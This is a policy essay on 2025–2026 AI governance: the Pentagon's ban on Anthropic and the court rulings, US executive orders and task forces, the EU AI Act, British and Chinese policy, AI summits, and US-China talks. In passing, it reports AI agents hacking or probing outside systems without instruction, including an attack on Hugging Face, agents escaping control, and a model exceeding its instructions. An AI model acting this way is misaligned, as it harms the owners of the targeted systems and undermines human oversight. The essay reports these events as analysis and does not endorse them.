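The Trump administration took its harshest action against an AI company because the company had restricted how its model could be used. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

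On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would cut Anthropic off. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, finding that the need was urgent and that no milder measure would do. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Hegseth used two laws that Congress had written to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, and two courts reached different conclusions about them. One of the laws defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract was not an adversary. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as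 "slim".

The other law, from 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts.

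The Pentagon had a serious argument for not relying on Anthropic, since an army doesn't want a supplier to decide mid-operation which orders its equipment will follow. But it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, without a ban that also covered contractors. The appeals court accepted the wider ban partly because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and costly. The court's reading of the law could apply to many ordinary products, since nearly every software supplier can change its product or cut off a customer. Another *National Law Review* article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

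The ban fits the theory of securitisation better than anything else in this record. Hegseth declared an urgent threat, asked for an exceptional measure, and persuaded a court to accept it. An earlier ruling in the case, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the needs of a military at war. Yet the ban doesn't follow from either of the usual security arguments. It did nothing to keep AI from attackers, and a country racing China loses some advantage when its military stops using one of its best models. The Pentagon was protecting its own control over how the military uses AI. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, The Korea Daily reported.

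The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which would make security partly a pretext. The appeals court thought the contract dispute was the real reason, because the Pentagon had kept seeking to do business with Anthropic during the company's years of public warnings about AI.

### The June 2026 order on cybersecurity

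By spring 2026 AI models had become much better at hacking, and Trump's advisers drafted an order in response. Some officials compared their plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before anyone can sell them. But according to Tech Policy Press, the draft already ruled out compulsory approval. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

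Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the event. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a version with 30 days instead of 90.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and much of the order addresses these well. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks, set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, and help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models".

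The rules for those models are much weaker. Participation is voluntary, and the test covers only cyber skills, so a model would not qualify for being dangerous in biology or hard to control. The two security arguments had opposite effects on the order. It was written because of worry about attackers, but worry about China kept it voluntary and shortened the review to a month.

Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which addresses misuse through existing laws. Those laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. This approach therefore doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack a month later, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to carry it out.

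### The accord and the task forces

By September several companies' AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, and industry leaders and members of Congress were calling for limits. On 29 September Trump signed an order to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents wherever the law allows. The name change gave officials no new power over AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also asked for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days.

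Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord the same day. Each company promised four things:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that hears from both and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

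This is close to a loss-of-control agenda. Two weeks after calling talk of AI catastrophe a hoax, the president asked companies to ensure that their models don't hack anyone "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify an auditor or a testing method, though the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Its structure resembles the one that American law requires listed companies to use for their accounts, but under that law executives who mislead the auditors can go to prison.

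Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. The government now considered the company fit to regulate itself, even though it also considered it a supply chain risk.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. Trump said their job was to make sure America "continues to lead the World". Clayton similarly said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

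RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the Force, at its first meeting, asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The agenda therefore includes loss of control, but it does not mention extinction or jobs.

Clayton is an intelligence chief, but he has sounded more like California's attorney general in saying that developers answer for what their products do. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, he told an interviewer, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and that experience may explain his position better than his current job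 does.

The Force later called incident reporting a national security duty that companies could not treat as voluntary. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story, mentions no way to check compliance and no penalty. The security framing made reporting sound compulsory but did not make it enforceable. Companies may comply anyway, because the government is a large customer and showed in March what it can do to a supplier.

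The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. The department defines the threat in the memo as misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force is to coordinate investigations, set priorities for prosecutors and write guidance, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also takes over the work of the unit that the attorney general created in January to challenge state AI laws. The same task force can therefore pursue foreign hackers and sue American states. Both jobs are supposed to protect American leadership in AI, but they have little else in common.

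### Did the framings cause the policies?

The events of 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of whether framings shape policy. AI policy reversed within days of the change of president in January 2025, although AI itself had changed little. The new framing could explain the reversal, but so could other things that changed with the president, including his party, his donors and his dislike of Biden's orders.

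From then until autumn 2026, the president and his stated aim stayed the same, but the administration moved from removing rules to early access for testers, outside audits and a demand for incident reports. Framing alone can't explain that shift. AI changed a great deal over the same period, and the appearance of models that could hack and agents that escaped is a better explanation. Trump still refused compulsory approval at every step, so his framing seems to have mattered most by ruling out certain policies.

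Industry interests often predict the same choices. Frontier developers had obvious reasons to want a single national rule, a shorter review and voluntary audits, and Trump gave them all three or tried to. Defense One reported the June order under the title *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he had rejected the earlier draft because of China, but he would have given the same reason in public if he had mainly been listening to executives. Evidence of who asked for the change to 30 days would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

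Industry interests don't explain everything either. The Pentagon's ban hurt a leading American developer, and so did the export restriction that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June. Companies also back some rules. OpenAI supported a California law, enacted by September 2026, that sets standards for independent AI auditors. If we count both opposition to rules and support for them as self-interest, the theory can explain any outcome, which makes it less useful than one that specifies beforehand which companies a rule would help.

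The legal powers that officials already had may explain the choice of instrument better than either theory.

| Legal power | What Congress wrote it for | How officials used it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act** | Supplying the military in wartime | Biden required safety reports from developers |
| **Broadband grants** | Connecting homes to fast internet | Trump put pressure on states to drop AI laws |
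| **Ban on deceptive business practices** | Protecting consumers | Trump asked the FTC to explain when it overrides state rules on models' answers |
| **Export-control law** | Keeping sensitive technology from foreigners | Officials restricted two American models |
| **Supply-chain security law** | Keeping sabotaged technology out of government | The Pentagon excluded an American company over its usage limits |

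Both Biden and Trump applied old laws to AI, for very different reasons. A president can use an old law without persuading Congress, but the law fits the new problem badly, and the next president can drop the policy in a day, as Trump did with the reports Biden required. Courts may limit the practice, though they have disagreed about Anthropic so far. Only Congress can create a power designed for AI, with its own purpose and limits.

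### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The result is weak evidence of which framing voters prefer. Where AI affected the campaigns, the issue was often data centres, which were "shaking up midterm races", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework, but that they could then struggle to convince voters that a law covers all their concerns. The framework covers child safety and electricity prices but not loss of control, so the easiest compromise would leave out the problem that prompted most of the autumn's warnings.

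Congress has more room to shape AI policy in bills that a president can't easily refuse. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes how the defence bill of December 2025 set up a committee of senior security officials to make policy on artificial general intelligence and barred intelligence agencies from using the Chinese model DeepSeek. The bill passed the same month Trump ordered his attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. Democrats could attach testing or reporting duties to the next defence bill, and could refuse to pass any law that overrides state AI laws.

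Bernie Sanders wants the government to treat AI development as a national emergency, using the language of security for a danger to all humanity. But under American law, the president declares emergencies and decides which special powers to use, so those decisions would fall to Trump, who has put staying ahead of China first.

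## How do other governments and international bodies frame AI?

Nearly every government with an AI policy promises to make AI safe, but Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the European Union, the United States and China mean quite different things by "safety". If so, governments could sign the same statement on "AI safety" and then write incompatible rules.

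### Does "safety" mean the same thing everywhere?

Guo and Zhang collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and President Biden's 2023 executive order. They used a program to record which terms appeared together in overlapping 15-word passages, then drew a network of about 50 terms for each set of texts. In the table, a term has "most links" if it connects to the most other terms. It is "most influential" if the terms it connects to are themselves well connected.

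| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most links** | High-risk, AI system, rights | Risk, rights, AI | Safety or security (*anquan*), AI, model |
| **Most influential** | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labels, content |
| **Closest to "safety"** | Health, security, trustworthy AI | Robustness, reliability, risk mitigation | Stability, evaluation, rights and interests |

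The European network looks like a certification process because it includes notified bodies, which are independent organisations that certify products. Guo and Zhang interpret the American network as engineering risk that each sector manages for itself, and the Chinese network as state control of information in the name of social order.

The European result is well supported. "Health" appears in 44% of the passages that contain "safety", as you would expect from a law modelled on product regulation. The American result is much weaker, because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 passages, the number that a single mention would produce, and the scoring method favours rare words. "Harm" appears with "safety" in ten times as many passages as "robustness" does, but ranks only eighth.

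The choice of American documents is a bigger problem. "Automated system" appears 209 times in them and "safety" only 26 times. This is the vocabulary of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Biden's White House published in October 2022. Privacy, bias and discrimination are also among the best-connected terms. The documents therefore seem to reflect the views of a government that framed AI in terms of present harms and left office in January 2025. The network has no term for China, competition or dominance, although these now recur throughout American policy.

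Translation complicates the Chinese result. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can't easily separate them. "Stability" may not mean social order, either. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide "safe, stable and continuous" services, which is close to what an American engineer would call reliability. Guo and Zhang's own measures also don't support their description of *anquan* as a unique bridge between technical and political terms. "Safety" links to 14 of the other 49 terms in all three networks, and it is no more of a bridge in the Chinese network than in the American one.

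The paper concludes that the three governments aren't regulating the same thing and that technical adjustments can't bring their rules into line. The texts support only the weaker claim that the same word triggers different procedures in each place. That makes cooperation harder, but not impossible. The United States and the EU, for example, regulate medicines under different laws and still accept each other's factory inspections. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of document from each government, since a product law and an executive order would be worded differently even if the governments agreed about AI.

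### The United Kingdom

Britain did more than any other government to put catastrophic risk on the diplomatic agenda. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said people could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases, though he didn't think anyone needed to worry about it yet. Days later he hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, so the institute has had to rely on companies' cooperation.

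Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Once in office, it gave more attention to growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had 50 recommendations, including "AI growth zones" with faster planning permission for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. The government repeatedly delayed its bill on powerful models, and *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that this was partly to align with the Trump administration.

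The same month, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change weakened the present-harm framing more than the extinction framing, though observers often treat the new name as a retreat from worries about extinction. The institute still studies loss of control. It launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 and later measured how often GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions.

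The strongest recent pressure for a British AI law comes from people concerned about rights. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models. Yet on 23 September the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). British ministers take the danger seriously and have one of the world's best public testing bodies, but they can't require a company to submit a model to it or stop the release of a model that does badly in its tests.

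### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines three ideas about what could go wrong, the oldest of which is product safety. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software for a medical device, a company must test it, document it and show that it complies with the rules, much as a lift manufacturer must.

The second idea is that AI can violate people's rights without injuring them. The Act therefore also treats systems for hiring, policing, border control and credit scoring as high-risk, and it bans a few practices, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour. These provisions turn the present-harm framing into product rules. They give officials a checklist to enforce, although certifying a system can't show that a particular person was treated fairly.

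Legislators added the third idea, "systemic risk", after ChatGPT appeared. It covers dangers that could spread from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 names four risks to assess: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

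The EU has accommodated both the security and extinction framings without mentioning rivals or extinction. Guo and Zhang describe European policy as certifying a static product, but in the European texts they studied, "systemic risk" appears 132 times and "fundamental rights" 135 times.

European leaders had already begun to worry about competitiveness. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology and that complicated rules were partly to blame. The Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in February 2025, and in November it proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, also because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

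The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. According to the *National Law Review*, it postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also included a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI tools that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

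The Commission's powers over general-purpose models went ahead in August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. This means it can already fine a frontier developer that ignores the risk of losing control of its models. The Act's main protections for people unfairly rejected by a hiring program don't apply until the end of 2027, though older laws on discrimination and privacy still do. Supporters of the original Act would probably have expected the opposite order. The high-risk rules would have reached thousands of European firms, while the powers over frontier models affect only a few companies, mostly American. This may explain why concerns about competitiveness focused mainly on the high-risk rules.

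### China

Chinese officials present growth and security as compatible goals. The 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and most later official texts repeat some version of this formula. The government's August 2025 target, for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027, is as ambitious as anything in the American AI Action Plan.

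In these texts, "security" covers hacking and stolen data, but also political content, since companies must uphold "core socialist values". It now also includes loss of control. A September 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee did not rule out AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. The framework is not binding, but it is evidence that people outside the West also worry about uncontrollable AI.

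Officials who pair growth with security still have to choose when the two conflict. In July 2026 new Chinese rules took effect for services that imitate human personality and emotion, such as AI companions. The draft of December 2025 would have made companies remind people that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have staff take over if someone mentioned suicide. It would also have banned content that endangers national security. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, planned to switch off their customised human-like agents as the rules approached. So the government was willing to give up some of the industry's growth to address dependence and harm to mental health, which people elsewhere would call present harms.

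China's message to other countries emphasises access to AI. In a speech in Shanghai that July, Xi Jinping warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and urged countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The proposal appeals to countries that can't afford American models, and it suits China commercially because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. But it is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, because developers can't withdraw a model once others have downloaded it.

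### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and the declarations show how far catastrophic risk has slipped down the agenda.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |
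| **Seoul, May 2024** | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China | Two examples of severe risk: help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight or copy themselves |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | No warning of catastrophe, only brief praise for the earlier summits' work on safety |
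| **New Delhi, February 2026** | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No warning of catastrophe; security appears mainly as a matter for voluntary measures |

The Seoul summit produced the most detailed commitments of the AI summits. Ministers agreed to work towards thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below such thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, but they described what a dangerous model might do.

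The Paris summit was about jobs, energy, public-interest AI and access for poorer countries. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He argued that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He attacked European technology laws in particular. He also promised that American AI would remain the world's best and warned other countries against depending on authoritarian governments for technology. The speech combined the opportunity framing with the argument about rivals, as American policy has done since.

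The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vance objected to international regulation and to the summit's priorities. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

The Indian hosts organised the New Delhi declaration around themes such as skills, access, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It attracted three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration. Many of them have no frontier developers but have hospitals and schools that could use AI, so it was reasonable for them to care more about access. A text that so many governments can sign is unlikely to contain anything that the United States or China dislikes.

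The declarations became less specific about danger between 2023 and 2026. New hosts, a wider membership and a new American president explain this better than the evidence about AI does, because models became much better at hacking and harder to monitor over the same period.

### The Security Council briefing

The United Nations took up catastrophic risk again on 23 September 2026, when France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic named misuse and loss of control as the two main global dangers. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents.

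Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025, called the dangers "real and imminent". Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that governments accountable to the public, rather than laboratories in San Francisco, should make the most important decisions. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face objected to "fear-based narratives" and pointed out that his company had used AI to defend itself in July. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else.

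Governments split roughly as they had at the summits. Britain and France wanted international rules, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own expertise and share good practice. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

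China's position has changed less than America's. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor people. In 2024 the American secretary of state chaired a meeting on AI.

Amodei called AI the most important global security issue in the world, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). In terms of securitisation theory, he was addressing the right audience, because the UN Security Council can impose binding measures on every country when it finds a threat to peace. But the United States and China can each veto those measures, even if a majority of the Council fully accepts his argument.

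### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have found it easier to talk to each other than to agree on global rules. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting economic officials in charge of the talks makes it easier to exchange concessions, but these officials spend most of their time on tariffs and farm exports.

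Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except for what they call the technology.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
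| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **The term "super intelligence"** | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| **Human control, after the November meeting** | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

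The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, although Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term. It matters more that neither statement defines an "incident". Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* understood the word differently. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that a government should send an alert when an autonomous agent gets into the other country's systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July attack would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

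Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own companies to report incidents. In the first few days after the July attack, an American official who answered a call from Beijing could not have explained the attack, because OpenAI didn't have an explanation yet. The channel would still have been useful, because saying "we don't know yet, and we are looking" is better than silence if the other side suspects a deliberate attack.

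In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next exchange was an hour-long meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any shared testing methods.

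Bessent reported one result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying, more generally, that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would be much broader, but it's hard to tell how broad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions in the same CNBC interview. It's also unclear what "involved" means, since it could include an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets.

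The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the summit, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. For the American side, then, the dialogue covers only accidents and misunderstandings. It could stop an escaped agent from starting a war, but it does not limit how fast either country builds more capable agents. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.
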